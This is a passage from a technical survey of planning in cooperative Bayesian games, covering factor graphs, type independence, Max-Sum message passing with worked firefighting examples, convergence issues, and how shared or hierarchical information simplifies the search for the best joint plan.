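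*Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games*, by Bhat and Leyton-Brown, builds a representation around this idea and illustrates it with ice-cream vendors choosing where to sell. The vertices of the graph are actions, not agents, and an agent's payoff depends on its own action and on how many agents chose each neighbouring action. *Bayesian Action-Graph Games*, by Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), adds private information. Each type of each agent has its own set of available actions, and a Bayesian network describes the types.

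In one of Jiang and Leyton-Brown's examples, players decide where on a grid of city blocks to open a coffee shop. A player's payoff depends on the player's type and on the numbers of shops in the same block, in the surrounding blocks and everywhere else. Jiang and Leyton-Brown prove that if each action has at most a fixed number of neighbours, the size of the description is polynomial in the numbers of players, actions and types. When the types are independent, they can also compute a player's expected payoff in polynomial time, even though the sum that defines it runs over exponentially many joint types and actions.

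Their algorithms use this computation to find an equilibrium, which for a team is only an agent-by-agent optimum. Finding the best plan can still be hard when agents are anonymous. The colouring game is NP-hard even though its two agents are interchangeable, since swapping their vertices and colours changes nothing. For games between players with different interests, *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2008) shows that equilibria can remain hard to compute even when the graph of actions is a tree, if there are many different kinds of player.

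Symmetry helps most when the team is large and each agent has few policies. If the agents are interchangeable in both their payoffs and the probabilities of their types, the value of a joint policy depends only on how many agents follow each individual policy. Twenty agents with two types and two actions each have about 10¹² joint policies, but there are only 1,771 ways to divide the agents among the four individual policies. With three types and three actions, each agent has 27 policies, and the number of divisions rises to about 6 × 10¹².

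Counting how many agents choose each option, instead of tracking each agent's choice, can also shrink the records in variable elimination. *Exploiting Anonymity in Approximate Linear Programming* combines counting with variable elimination for planning with many agents. Suppose a dispatcher has 19 neighbours with two options each, and only the number who choose the first option matters. Removing the dispatcher first then creates a record with 20 entries instead of 524,288, which makes this elimination order practical.

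In *DelAC*, Lee and Hung (2026) use symmetry in games between teams of identical members, such as fleets of robots. They prove that such a game always has an equilibrium in which all members of a team follow the same randomized rule. To compute expected payoffs, they sum over the number of agents who take each action, which reduces the computation from exponential to polynomial in the number of agents.

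However, requiring all agents to use the same rule can greatly reduce the payoff of a single cooperative team, as it did for the two agents who earned a payoff only at different houses. If a team of 20 agents without private information earns 1 for each of 20 houses that at least one agent visits, it earns 20 when a planner assigns each agent a different house. The best common rule is to pick a house at random, which earns the team 12.8 on average.

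## Splitting the expected payoff by joint type

Even when the team payoff splits among small groups of agents, each agent's whole policy is still a single variable with exponentially many values. A planner can avoid such large variables by treating an agent's action for each type as a separate variable. The expected payoff then splits into much smaller terms, because an action chosen for one type matters only when that type occurs.

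### Type independence

Each joint type's contribution to the value of a joint policy depends only on the actions the policy chooses for the individual types in that joint type. For example, agent 1's action when it sees flames does not affect the contribution from the case where neither agent sees flames. Oliehoek and colleagues call this property *type independence*.

Type independence holds in every cooperative Bayesian game, whereas only some teams have agent independence. Type independence follows because the value is defined as an average over joint types, and an agent has only one type in any play of the game. If two agents have 50 types each, changing what one of them does at one type alters only 50 of the 2,500 contributions to that average.

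Branch and bound already uses type independence when it builds a plan one joint type at a time, and so does the weighted-constraint formulation. Oliehoek and colleagues (2012) make it explicit as a graph, so that general methods for maximizing a sum of small terms can use it too.

### The graph of the firefighting game

A *factor graph* has one node for each variable to be chosen and one for each term of the sum, called a factor. A line joins each factor to every variable it depends on. In the firefighting game, the variables are the four actions the planner must choose, and the factors are the four contributions.

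| Contribution | Agent 1's choice | Agent 2's choice |
|---|---|---|
| F, F | Action on seeing flames | Action on seeing flames |
| F, N | Action on seeing flames | Action on seeing none |
| N, F | Action on seeing none | Action on seeing flames |
| N, N | Action on seeing none | Action on seeing none |

Each variable appears in exactly two contributions, so the graph is a single ring of eight nodes in which variables and contributions alternate. Each contribution node holds the four numbers in its row of the table of contributions, and together these nodes hold the sixteen numbers that describe the game.

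### Splitting by agent and by type together

This graph is impractical for a large team because it has a factor for every joint type, and each factor depends on one variable from every agent. With 20 agents and three types each, it would have about 3.5 billion factors.

If the payoff also splits among small groups, the planner can divide each local payoff function by local joint type. This gives *local contributions*,

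$$C^e_{\theta_e}(a_e) = \Pr(\theta_e)\, u^e(\theta_e, a_e),$$

and the value of a joint policy is their sum over all local payoff functions and all local joint types:

$$V(\beta) = \sum_e \sum_{\theta_e} C^e_{\theta_e}(\beta_e(\theta_e)).$$

For the line of three agents and four houses, the combined graph has six variables and eight local contributions. Four involve agents 1 and 2, and the other four involve agents 2 and 3. Agent 1's action on seeing flames affects only two of the eight.

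The three possible graphs differ in the number and size of their factors. As before, there are $n$ agents, each with $A$ actions and $T$ types, and the largest scope contains $k$ agents. Let $\rho$ be the number of local payoff functions.

| Graph splits by | Variables | Values per variable | Factors | Entries per factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | $n$ | $A^T$ | $\rho$ | $A^{Tk}$ |
| Type only | $nT$ | $A$ | $T^n$ | $A^n$ |
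| Agent and type | $nT$ | $A$ | $\rho\,T^k$ | $A^k$ |

Splitting the payoff only by agent leaves the number of types in the exponent, and splitting it only by type leaves the number of agents. The combined graph splits it both ways, which leaves only $k$ in the exponent. The line of 20 agents, each with three actions and three types, shows the difference.

| Graph splits by | Factors | Entries per factor | Entries in all |
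|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 19 | 729 | 13,851 |
| Type only | about 3.5 billion | about 3.5 billion | about 10¹⁹ |
| Agent and type | 171 | 9 | 1,539 |

The combined graph has the same number of entries as the local payoff tables, so it takes no more space than the description of the game. With 20 types per agent, it would have 68,400 entries, while the graph that splits only by agent would have about 2 × 10²⁰.

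### Why variable elimination gains little

Variable elimination can create large records even when the factors are small. The combined graph has induced width at least $(k-1)\,T$, so the largest record has at least $A^{(k-1)T}$ entries and the cost remains exponential in the number of types.

To prove this, take a local payoff function with $k$ agents in its scope, and let agent $i$'s action at type $\theta_i$ be the first variable that the planner removes from any of the function's contributions. The function has a contribution for every combination of its agents' types, so this variable shares a contribution with each other agent's action at every type. None of those $(k-1)\,T$ variables has been removed yet, so the record that replaces agent $i$'s variable depends on all of them.

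With two agents, each record lists one agent's best response at one type to every policy of the other, so elimination is the same computation as leaving one agent out of the enumeration. If each agent has three actions and 20 types, each record has $3^{20}$ entries, or about 3.5 billion.

In longer lines of agents, the combined graph can make elimination slower. When the planner removes the first variable of an agent in the middle, the record depends on that agent's $T-1$ remaining types and on all $T$ types of the next agent. With three actions and three types, the largest record has 3⁵ = 243 entries, compared with 27 on the agents-only graph, and removing a whole agent takes 1,053 sums instead of 729. In experiments published in 2011, Oliehoek and colleagues found that elimination was no faster on the combined graph than on the agents-only graph, and sometimes slightly slower.

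The 2011 article states that the width is at least the number of types of the agent with the most types, while the 2012 paper states that it is at least $k-1$ times the number of types of the agent with the fewest. If all agents have equally many types, both statements are true, and the later one is stronger when $k$ exceeds 2. If the numbers differ, the earlier statement can be false. For example, if agent 1 has four types, agent 2 has a thousand, and the planner removes agent 2's variables first, every record depends only on agent 1's four variables. The width is then 4, which satisfies the 2012 bound but is below the 2011 bound of 1,000.

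Both versions also take for granted that every local joint type can occur. A joint type with probability zero contributes nothing whatever the agents do, so the planner can delete its factor, and the step "shares a contribution with every combination" then fails. The easy cases of Tsitsiklis and Athans show how much this can matter:

- If each type of either agent is compatible with at most two types of the other agent, deleting the empty factors leaves only chains and rings. The width is then at most 2, however many types there are.
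- If the two agents' readings never differ by more than $D$ steps, with $D$ at least 1, the width is at most $2D$.
- In the colouring game on 100 vertices in a row, each agent has 100 types and there are about 10⁹⁵ joint policies, but the width is 2.

The theorem therefore holds for a graph that includes a factor for every local joint type, even the empty ones. It shows how hard elimination must be only if every local joint type has positive probability and a payoff that depends on the joint action. Random games like those Oliehoek and colleagues generated for their tests satisfy both conditions.

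### How Max-Sum works

Elimination takes a lot of computation because a record must list a reply to every combination of several variables. *Max-Sum*, which the 2011 article calls Max-Plus, instead passes messages along the factor graph, each about only one variable. Oliehoek and colleagues trace the method to Judea Pearl, who introduced it in 1988 as "belief revision" for finding the most probable explanation of evidence.

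Let $v$ be a variable, meaning one agent's action at one type, and let $c$ be a contribution that depends on it. A message between them is a list of numbers, one for each action. The message from the variable to the contribution adds up what the variable has received from its other contributions:

$$q_{v \to c}(a_v) = \sum_{c' \neq c} r_{c' \to v}(a_v).$$

The message in the other direction gives, for each action of $v$, the most that the contribution and everything beyond it appear able to deliver if the other variables respond in the best way:

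$$r_{c \to v}(a_v) = \max_{a_{c \setminus v}} \Big[\, C_c(a_c) + \sum_{v' \neq v} q_{v' \to c}(a_{v'}) \Big].$$

Here $a_c$ is the joint action of all the variables in $c$, and the maximum runs over the actions of every variable in $c$ except $v$. At any point the planner can stop and read off a plan by choosing, for each variable, the action with the largest total of incoming messages:

$$a_v^* = \arg\max_{a_v} \sum_{c} r_{c \to v}(a_v).$$

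Each outgoing message leaves out whatever arrived over the same link, so that no node immediately receives its own message back. On a graph with loops, the values in the messages can still grow without limit, so programs subtract a constant from each message, as *Conditional Max-Sum for Asynchronous Multiagent Decision Making* (2025) describes. This does not change the plan, because only the differences between the actions' values matter.

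In the firefighting game, suppose all messages from the variables start at zero. In the first round, each contribution then sends, for each action, its largest entry consistent with that action. "Leave" means going to house 1 for agent 1 and house 3 for agent 2, and "stay" means going to house 2 for both.

| Receiving variable | Contribution | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 on seeing flames | F, F | 0.239 | 0.248 |
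| | F, N | 0.471 | 0.450 |
| Agent 1 on seeing none | N, F | 0.391 | 0.632 |
| | N, N | 1.199 | 1.770 |
| Agent 2 on seeing flames | F, F | 0.248 | 0.239 |
| | N, F | 0.632 | 0.570 |
| Agent 2 on seeing none | F, N | 0.312 | 0.471 |
| | N, N | 1.208 | 1.770 |

When agent 1 sees flames, leaving totals 0.710 and staying 0.698, so it leaves. When agent 2 sees flames, leaving totals 0.880 and staying 0.809, so it leaves too. Both agents stay when they see no flames. This is the second-best plan, worth 3.08. The agents choose it because each message so far assumes that the other agent will take whichever action best suits that one contribution.

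The second round corrects the error. The variable for agent 2 on seeing flames now passes on to the contribution (F, F) what it received from (N, F), which was 0.632 for leaving and 0.570 for staying. The new message from (F, F) to agent 1 is therefore

$$\max(0.207 + 0.632,\; 0.239 + 0.570) = 0.839$$

for leaving and

$$\max(0.248 + 0.632,\; 0.210 + 0.570) = 0.880$$

for staying. From the other side, (F, N) now includes what (N, N) reported, and its message is 2.241 for leaving and 2.220 for staying. The totals are 3.080 for leaving and 3.100 for staying, so agent 1 now stays. The other three choices do not change, and the plan is the best one.

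The two totals are also the exact values of the best plan in which agent 1 leaves on seeing flames and the best plan in which it stays. Further rounds do not change any of the four choices, and after the third round the differences within each message stay the same too. The ring causes no trouble in this game because the case (N, N) favours staying so strongly that the difference within each message it sends is the same whatever messages it receives. No influence can therefore travel all the way around, so the ring behaves like a chain.

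### The cost of a round

The amount of computation in one round follows from the number of messages. Let $F$ be the number of factors, $k$ the largest number of variables in a factor, $l$ the largest number of factors that a variable belongs to, and $m$ the largest number of values a variable can take. There are at most $Fk$ links, and each link carries one message in each direction.

- A message from a variable adds up at most $l-1$ lists of $m$ numbers. All such messages together take about $m\,l\,F\,k$ operations.
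- A message from a factor adds $k-1$ lists to a table of $m^k$ entries and then takes maxima. All of these together take about $F\,k^2\,m^k$ operations.

The sum of the two is at most of the order of $m^k k^2\, l\, F$. On the combined graph, $m = A$ and $F$ is at most $\rho\,T^k$. Let $\rho_*$ be the largest number of local payoff functions that any one agent takes part in. Each of them gives a variable at most $T^{k-1}$ contributions, one for each combination of the other agents' types, so $l$ is at most $\rho_* T^{k-1}$. Substituting these gives the cost that Oliehoek and colleagues prove:

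$$O\left(A^k \cdot k^2 \cdot \rho\, \rho_* \cdot T^{2k-1}\right).$$

For the line of 20 agents, each with three actions and 20 types, $\rho = 19$, $\rho_* = 2$ and $k = 2$, so the formula gives about 11 million operations. Elimination on the agents-only graph needs about 10¹⁹ sums to remove a single agent.

The bound is also looser than necessary because it multiplies two operation counts that can be added instead. If each variable sums all its incoming messages once and then subtracts one of them for each outgoing message, a round takes on the order of $k^2\rho\,(AT)^k$ operations. This is $k^2$ times the size of the local payoff tables, or about 270,000 operations in the same example. No method that reads the tables can avoid the exponent $k$.

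This is the running time of one round, and we can't know in advance how many rounds Max-Sum needs to converge, or whether it will converge at all. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds keeps the total running time polynomial for any fixed $k$, but gives no guarantee about the quality of the plan.

### Why loops remove the guarantee

Max-Sum is exact if the factor graph is a tree. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the number of rounds by the graph's diameter, the largest distance between two nodes. *Max-Product Belief Propagation for Linear Programming* (2014) adds that the best solution must be unique, because if several solutions tie, the variables might pick their parts from different ones.

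The combined graph is almost never a tree. Whenever two agents share a local payoff function and each has two types that can occur in all four combinations, the graph contains the same ring as in the firefighting game. A message can travel around the ring and return to the variable where it started, and the algorithm then counts information that came from that variable as new evidence.

*Equivalence of LP Relaxation and Max-Product for Weighted Matching in General Graphs* (2007) describes the effect with a *computation tree*. The tree starts from one variable and adds its neighbours, then their neighbours, with one step for each round of Max-Sum. On a graph with loops, the same variable appears in the tree many times. Max-Sum finds the best solution for the tree, where copies of a variable may take different actions, but in the game an agent has only one action at each type.

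The messages can settle on the right answer, settle on a wrong one, or never settle. *On the Slow Convergence to Trivial Solutions of Algorithms for Hard Optimization* (2026) still lists the same three outcomes for general graphs with loops. *MAP estimation via agreement on (hyper)trees* notes that problems where the messages settle on a wrong answer are easy to construct.

Messages can fail to settle in a game with the same ring as the firefighting problem. Two agents each see flames or none, all four joint types are equally likely, and each agent has the same two actions. The team earns 1 if the agents choose the same action, except when both see flames, in which case they must choose different actions. No joint policy succeeds in all four cases, so the best value is 0.75. Suppose one variable starts with a small preference for the first action. The three contributions that reward choosing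 the same action pass this preference on unchanged, and the fourth reverses it. The preference therefore reverses with each trip around the ring and keeps alternating forever.

The usual remedy is *damping*, in which the sender transmits a weighted average of the old message and the newly computed one. *Deep Attentive Belief Propagation* (2022) reports that a well-chosen weight can drastically increase the chance of convergence and improve the result. The 2026 paper on coordination graphs uses a damping factor of 0.3, stops after ten rounds, and finds nearly optimal solutions with up to ten agents when the payoff terms involve pairs of agents. In the ring that reverses preferences, however, damping shrinks every preference to zero, so the messages settle on equal values for both actions.

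The colouring game produces such a tie in every round. Whichever colour one agent names, the other agent has a permitted colour to name, so each contribution's message has the same value for all three colours. If the planner breaks all ties in favour of the first colour, both agents name that colour for every vertex. On four vertices all joined to one another, this plan earns 0.25, although 0.875 is possible. Small random additions to the payoffs break the ties, but the messages then depend more on the random numbers than on the graph.

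When each payoff term involves two agents, a theorem of Weiss and Freeman limits how a settled answer without ties can be improved. No change can improve it if the changed variables and the links between them form only trees or single rings. One agent's variables meet this condition because they share no contributions, since an agent cannot have two types at once. The answer is therefore an agent-by-agent optimum. The theorem also rules out some improvements that two agents could make together. In the game with the large and the small house, agents who improve their plan one at a time can get stuck at the small house, but Max-Sum sends both to the large one. The theorem also implies that a settled answer without ties is the best plan for any game whose graph is a single ring, including the firefighting game.

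### Tests on random games

Oliehoek and colleagues tested the methods on randomly generated games. They started with agents who shared no payoffs and added local payoff functions of $k$ agents each until a path connected every pair of agents. They drew the payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and drew the probabilities uniformly before scaling them to sum to 1. They generated 1,000 games for each setting and allowed each method 5 seconds and 1 gigabyte of memory per game. Max-Sum ran with a damping factor of 0.2 for at most 25 rounds and restarted ten times.

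With pairwise payoffs, three actions and three types, BaGaBaB could solve games with up to four agents. Variable elimination on the combined graph was consistently faster, though it cannot make good use of type independence. Its average time suggests that it would have finished within the limit for six agents too, but the results omit any setting in which even one of the 1,000 games exceeded the limits. Max-Sum found better plans than two other approximate methods, alternating maximization and cross-entropy search, and was faster in all but the smallest games.

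A second test compared Max-Sum on two graphs for teams of 10 agents or more, with pairwise payoffs, four actions, four types and a limit of 30 seconds per game.

| Graph | Values per variable | Entries per local payoff function | Largest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 256 | 65,536 | 50 agents |
| Agent and type | 4 | 256 | 725 agents |

The method is the same in both rows, so the difference comes from the graph. Memory, not time, limited the combined version to 725 agents. (The conclusions of both the article and the paper give 750.) The versions that split only by type did much worse because their number of factors grows exponentially with team size.

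### How good were the plans?

The two accounts of these tests disagree about the quality of Max-Sum's solutions. In 2012, Oliehoek and colleagues wrote that Max-Sum found the optimum whenever they could compute it, and that their results for $k = 3$ were "qualitatively similar" to those for pairs. In their fuller 2011 article, they wrote that for $k = 3$ the Max-Sum methods "typically do not attain the true optimum".

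The 2012 claim agrees with the 2011 article on pairwise payoffs, for which the article also reports optimal values. For $k = 3$, the article's statistics suggest how both statements came about. Max-Sum's average payoff did not differ significantly from that of exact elimination (the smallest p-value was 0.62, for six agents). A test of averages can show that the losses were small compared with the variation between games, but not that Max-Sum found the optimum in each game, and the article reports that it usually did not. The 2012 claim therefore holds for pairs, but for groups of three it is safer to conclude only that Max-Sum came close on average. On the agents-only graph, its payoffs for groups of three were worse and more erratic.

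Oliehoek and colleagues point out that, for teams too large to solve exactly, the payoff kept growing in proportion to the number of local payoff functions. This shows that the plans did not get worse as the team grew. However, a method that always achieved 90 per cent of the optimum would produce the same proportional growth, so the test does not measure how far the plans were from the best one.

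Tests on random payoffs may also overstate how well the method works. When every table contains independent random numbers, some joint actions are clearly better than others, and the messages can carry those differences. The colouring game has no such differences, and a designed team with many equally good conventions may be more like the colouring game than a random one.

### Firefighting on a map

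*Generalized firefighting*, a more realistic test, places houses and agents at random on a square. Each agent can observe and fight fires at only its nearest houses, and at most $k$ agents can reach any one house. Each house has a fire level $x$, and an agent observing it sees flames with probability 0.2 if the level is 0, 0.5 if it is 1 and 0.8 if it is higher. If $g$ agents go to the house, the team's payoff for it is $-x \cdot 0.7^{\,g}$. For a house at level 2, the payoff is $-2$ if nobody goes, $-1.4$ if one agent goes and $-0.98$ if two go, so the second agent helps less than the first.

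Each method had 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. Max-Sum handled larger teams than the other methods and scaled best with the number of actions. Its running time was sensitive to $k$, though it grew much more slowly than the worst case when there were many houses per agent. Type independence removes the exponential dependence on the number of types, but each additional house an agent observes doubles that number, so the running time still grew exponentially with the number of houses observed.

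All methods found plans of the same value, so this test is of little use for comparing their quality. The values likely matched because there were many houses relative to the agents' choices. In the standard setting, ten agents with three choices each have 30 choices among 36 houses, or 1.2 houses per choice. On average, fewer than one agent can reach a given house, so most decisions need little coordination. The article also varied the density, but it reports only running times for those games.

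### Message passing that always converges

Oliehoek and colleagues suggest replacing Max-Sum with a variant that is guaranteed to converge. These variants start from an upper bound, such as the pooled value, and lower it by moving amounts between contributions that share a variable, as Kumar and Zilberstein's solver does. Any amount added to one contribution for an action is subtracted from another for the same action, so the separate maxima change but the value of every plan stays the same.

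In the firefighting game, two moves are enough. The planner moves 0.021 from (F, N) to (F, F) whenever agent 1 leaves on seeing flames, and 0.012 from (N, F) to (F, F) whenever agent 2 does.

| Contribution | Largest entry before | Largest entry after |
|---|---|---|
| F, F | 0.248 | 0.260 |
| F, N | 0.471 | 0.450 |
| N, F | 0.632 | 0.620 |
| N, N | 1.770 | 1.770 |
| Sum | 3.121 | 3.100 |

The new sum equals the value of the best plan, as the weighted-constraint bound did. A convergent method's messages are these moves, and they never raise the bound from one round to the next.

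Voráček and Werner (2024), in *Convergence of Some Convex Message Passing Algorithms to a Fixed Point*, proved that the messages themselves converge in the common versions of this method, a question that had been open for decades. The number of rounds until no message changes by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The proof is difficult because many steps leave the bound unchanged, yet the method cannot skip them. Voráček and Werner found another quantity, a weighted sum of the terms sorted by size, that falls at every step that changes anything. Convergence also depends on the rule for choosing among equally good moves. If each step picks the midpoint of all the best moves, the method can cycle.

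The messages can converge to a poor bound, stopping where no single move lowers it although several moves together would. Even the lowest bound that such moves can reach is only the value of the linear program with fractional choices, which is 1 for every colouring game. *Tighter relaxations for MAP-MRF optimization via Singleton Arc Consistency* (2026) strengthens the linear program by adding constraints on groups of three variables. In a two-agent game, such a group could be two types of one agent and one type of the other.

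*Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs* (2026) describes another approach, which passes messages between larger neighbourhoods of variables. For the related task of summing over all combinations instead of finding the best one, the updates reach a unique fixed point in at most as many rounds as there are variables. This bound doesn't limit the computation within each round, and unless P = NP, a method of this kind that found the best plan exactly for every two-agent game would need more than polynomial time in some rounds.

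*MAP Estimation, Message Passing, and Perfect Graphs* (Jebara, 2009) gives a condition under which convergent message passing finds the exact optimum. It converts the problem into a new graph. For a cooperative Bayesian game, this graph has a vertex for every joint action at every joint type, and an edge between any two vertices that cannot both be part of one plan. If the graph is *perfect*, the linear program has a whole-number solution whatever the payoffs are, and convergent message passing finds it. A graph is perfect if neither it nor its complement contains a ring of odd length, five or more, with no edges cutting across it. Trees of pairwise terms always produce perfect graphs.

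The 2011 article relies on this result when it proposes that convergent message passing could solve every game with two actions and a "perfect interaction graph". This cannot be right as stated unless P = NP, because the interaction graph of a two-agent game is a single edge, which is perfect, and Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that two-agent games with two actions are NP-hard. Jebara's theorem instead requires the converted graph to be perfect. The firefighting game's converted graph has 16 vertices and contains a ring of five without shortcuts, so it is not perfect and the theorem does not cover the game, even though the linear program happens to give the exact answer for its particular payoffs.

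## Using information that agents share

The methods so far treat each agent's type as private. In many teams, however, agents share some of what they know, and a planner can use this to find the best plan with less search. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, call the pattern of who knows what, and when, the team's *information structure*. Two patterns help a great deal: a signal that every agent sees, and a chain in which each agent knows everything the agent below it knows.

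### A signal that everyone sees

Suppose a neighbour truthfully announces over a loudspeaker whether house 1 is burning before the two firefighters act. Each agent then has four types, because it can see flames or no flames after either announcement. Each agent therefore has 16 policies, and the team has 256 joint policies.

Both agents know which announcement they heard, so their actions after one announcement do not affect the payoff after the other. The value is therefore a sum of two parts, one for each announcement, that the planner can maximize separately. Each part is a game with 16 joint policies, so the planner needs 16 + 16 = 32 evaluations instead of 256.

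| Announcement | Probability | Best plan | Part of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 is burning | 0.15 | Agent 1 goes to house 1, agent 2 stays at house 2 | 0.600 |
| House 1 is not burning | 0.85 | Agent 1 stays at house 2, agent 2 goes where it sees flames | 2.615 |

The announcement raises the value from 3.10 to 3.215. If only agent 1 heard it, the best value would be 3.195, and the game would not split, because agent 2 would have to follow the same rule in both cases.

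*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) introduces this *common-information approach* with an example of the same size. An imaginary coordinator sees only the common signal and gives each agent a *prescription*, a policy that depends only on that agent's private information. This turns the team problem into one for a single decision maker. The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because every agent sees the signal and can look up its own prescription.

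If the signal has $S$ values and leaves each agent with $T$ private types, splitting the game by signal value reduces the number of joint policies to compare from $A^{TnS}$ to $S \cdot A^{Tn}$. $S$ is no longer in the exponent, but $T$ still is. A signal that gives no information about the private types therefore produces $S$ games, each with as many joint policies as the game without the signal.

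Shared information often comes from delayed communication. Suppose two agents each make ten yes-or-no observations before a single decision between two actions. Without sharing, each agent has 1,024 types, and the team has about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶ joint policies. If every observation reaches the other agent two steps late, both agents know each other's first eight observations when they decide, so only the last two remain private. There are 65,536 possible shared histories, and each leaves a game with four types per agent and 256 joint policies, so the planner compares about 17 million joint policies in all. The agents could also wait until they know the shared history and then each solve only that one game, provided they break ties the same way.

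Saldi extends the approach to continuous observations and actions. The coordinator then chooses among infinitely many prescriptions, so a best one may not exist. Saldi proves that one does exist under certain continuity conditions.

### Almost knowing the same thing

The game splits only on information that is *common knowledge*, meaning that all agents know it, all know that they all know it, and so on. Agents can have nearly the same information without any of it being common knowledge. Suppose two agents measure the same temperature in whole degrees, and their readings never differ by more than one. An agent that reads 20 knows that the other reads 19, 20 or 21. But an agent that reads 21 must allow for the other reading 22, and an agent that reads 22 must allow for the other reading 23. This chain continues through the whole scale, so the agents have no common knowledge about the temperature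 and the game does not split.

A planner who has the table of joint types can find the pieces by linking any two possible joint types in which some agent has the same type. Each connected group is a separate game. This is easy for a short table, but *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019) warns that finding out what is common knowledge can take a lot of computation in general. It recommends splitting on *public* information instead, which agents receive in a way that makes it obvious everyone has it. The loudspeaker announcement is an example.

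### One firefighter learns what the other sees

One-way sharing can also help. Suppose agent 1 has a radio that can send but not receive, so agent 2 learns what agent 1 sees. The planner can now consider each of agent 1's types separately. For each action of agent 1, it finds agent 2's best reply at each joint type and adds up the contributions, shown here in brackets.

| Agent 1 sees | Agent 1 goes to | Agent 2's reply on seeing flames | Agent 2's reply on seeing none | Sum |
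|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flames | H1 | H2 (0.239) | H2 (0.471) | 0.710 |
| Flames | H2 | H3 (0.248) | H2 (0.450) | 0.698 |
| None | H1 | H2 (0.391) | H2 (1.199) | 1.590 |
| None | H2 | H3 (0.632) | H2 (1.770) | 2.402 |

The value is 0.710 + 2.402 = 3.112. Agent 1 should now go to house 1 when it sees flames, although it knows no more than it did before. Without the radio, agent 1 stayed at house 2 because agent 2 might leave too. With the radio, agent 2 knows when agent 1 is leaving and then stays at house 2, even if it sees flames at house 3.

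If the radio works in the other direction, agent 1 learns what agent 2 sees.

| Agent 2 sees | Agent 2 goes to | Agent 1's reply on seeing flames | Agent 1's reply on seeing none | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flames | H2 | H1 (0.239) | H2 (0.570) | 0.809 |
| Flames | H3 | H2 (0.248) | H2 (0.632) | 0.880 |
| None | H2 | H1 (0.471) | H2 (1.770) | 2.241 |
| None | H3 | H2 (0.312) | H2 (1.208) | 1.520 |

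The value is now 0.880 + 2.241 = 3.121, the most that pooling could give. The same amount of communication therefore adds 0.021 to the value in this direction but only 0.012 in the other.

The directions differ because only agent 1 needs the other agent's information. In the best pooled plan, agent 2 goes to house 3 exactly when it sees flames there, whatever agent 1 sees. When agent 1 sees flames, its best action depends on agent 2's type, since it should leave only if agent 2 stays. If the message goes from agent 1 to agent 2, the team loses 0.009 when both see flames, because agent 1 has already left when agent 2 should be the one to leave.

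The team gains more by informing agent 1 than by informing agent 2, even though agent 1 ignores its own observation in the best plan without a radio and agent 2 reacts to what it sees. In general, sharing in one direction is as good as pooling whenever some best pooled plan makes the sender's action depend only on the sender's own type.

### Choosing actions one type at a time

Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, extend the calculation to teams of any size in which information passes up a chain. Each agent knows everything that the agent below it knows, plus something of its own. One of their examples is a platoon of automated vehicles in which each vehicle sends all its information to the one behind it. They also describe the pattern as a dominant management style in corporations, governments and armies. But they assume that information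 moves up the chain instantly and at no cost, the kind of assumption that Marschak's theory of teams set out to avoid.

Let $o_i$ be what agent $i$ observes itself, so that its type is the list $o_{1:i} = (o_1, \dots, o_i)$. The planner starts with the contributions, $W_n(o_{1:n}, a_{1:n}) = C_{o_{1:n}}(a_{1:n})$, and works down the chain:

$$W_i(o_{1:i}, a_{1:i}) = \sum_{o_{i+1}} \max_{a_{i+1}} W_{i+1}(o_{1:i+1}, a_{1:i+1}).$$

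The value of the game is $\sum_{o_1} \max_{a_1} W_1(o_1, a_1)$. With agent 2 at the top, the four values of $W_1$ are the sums in the first of the two radio tables. The planner recovers the plan by going back up the chain, starting with agent 1's best action for each observation.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that the planner can always optimize the agents' policies one after another, because a maximum over joint policies equals a series of nested maxima. This holds even if the agents share no information, and *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) builds on it for problems with many steps.

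The second part shows that the planner can choose each agent's action separately for each type. Ordinarily, agent $n$'s best action at a type depends on an average over the other agents' types and their actions at those types. In a chain, agent $n$'s type reveals all the other types and, together with the policies chosen so far, determines the other agents' actions. The average then covers a single joint type, so the best action depends only on that joint type and the lower-numbered agents' actions. Once the planner has chosen agent $n$'s replies, agent $n-1$ knows the most among the remaining agents, so the same argument applies to it, and so on down to agent 1.

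### Why the information must be nested

The second part fails in the original firefighting game, where neither agent knows the other's type. Suppose agent 2 sees flames. If agent 1 always chooses house 2, agent 2 does better at house 3 than at house 2 (0.880 against 0.780). If agent 1 chooses house 2 when it sees flames but house 1 when it sees none, agent 2 does better at house 2 (0.601 against 0.511). Agent 1 does the same thing on seeing flames in both cases, so agent 2's best choice depends on what agent 1 does when it sees none. The planner therefore cannot choose agent 1's two actions separately.

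The order of the sums and maxima shows the difference. With private types, the value of a two-agent game is

$$\max_{\beta_1} \sum_{\theta_2} \max_{a_2} \sum_{\theta_1} C_\theta(\beta_1(\theta_1), a_2),$$

whereas if agent 2 also learns agent 1's type, it is

$$\sum_{\theta_1} \max_{a_1} \sum_{\theta_2} \max_{a_2} C_\theta(a_1, a_2).$$

The first expression begins with a search over whole policies, of which there are $A^T$. The second involves only single actions.

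A planner who uses the second expression for a team without a radio would report 3.112 instead of 3.10. That is still a useful upper bound, since extra information cannot hurt the team. It is tighter than the pooled value of 3.121 and takes about as little work to compute. In the colouring game, however, it is no tighter, because one agent who knows both vertices is enough to reach the pooled value.

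The chain also has to be complete. If two agents report to the same superior but not to each other, the planner can work out the superior's replies, but the subordinates still face an ordinary two-agent game, which is NP-hard in general. Peralez and colleagues suggest further research on tree-shaped hierarchies in which agents at the same level are independent.

With only two agents, a chain means that one agent knows everything the other knows. Peralez and colleagues cite assistance games as an example. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the parameters that determine it. If a coordinator tells the human which action to take for each possible goal, ten goals and five actions give about 9.8 million prescriptions to consider at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse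 Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information.

### How much computation the chain saves

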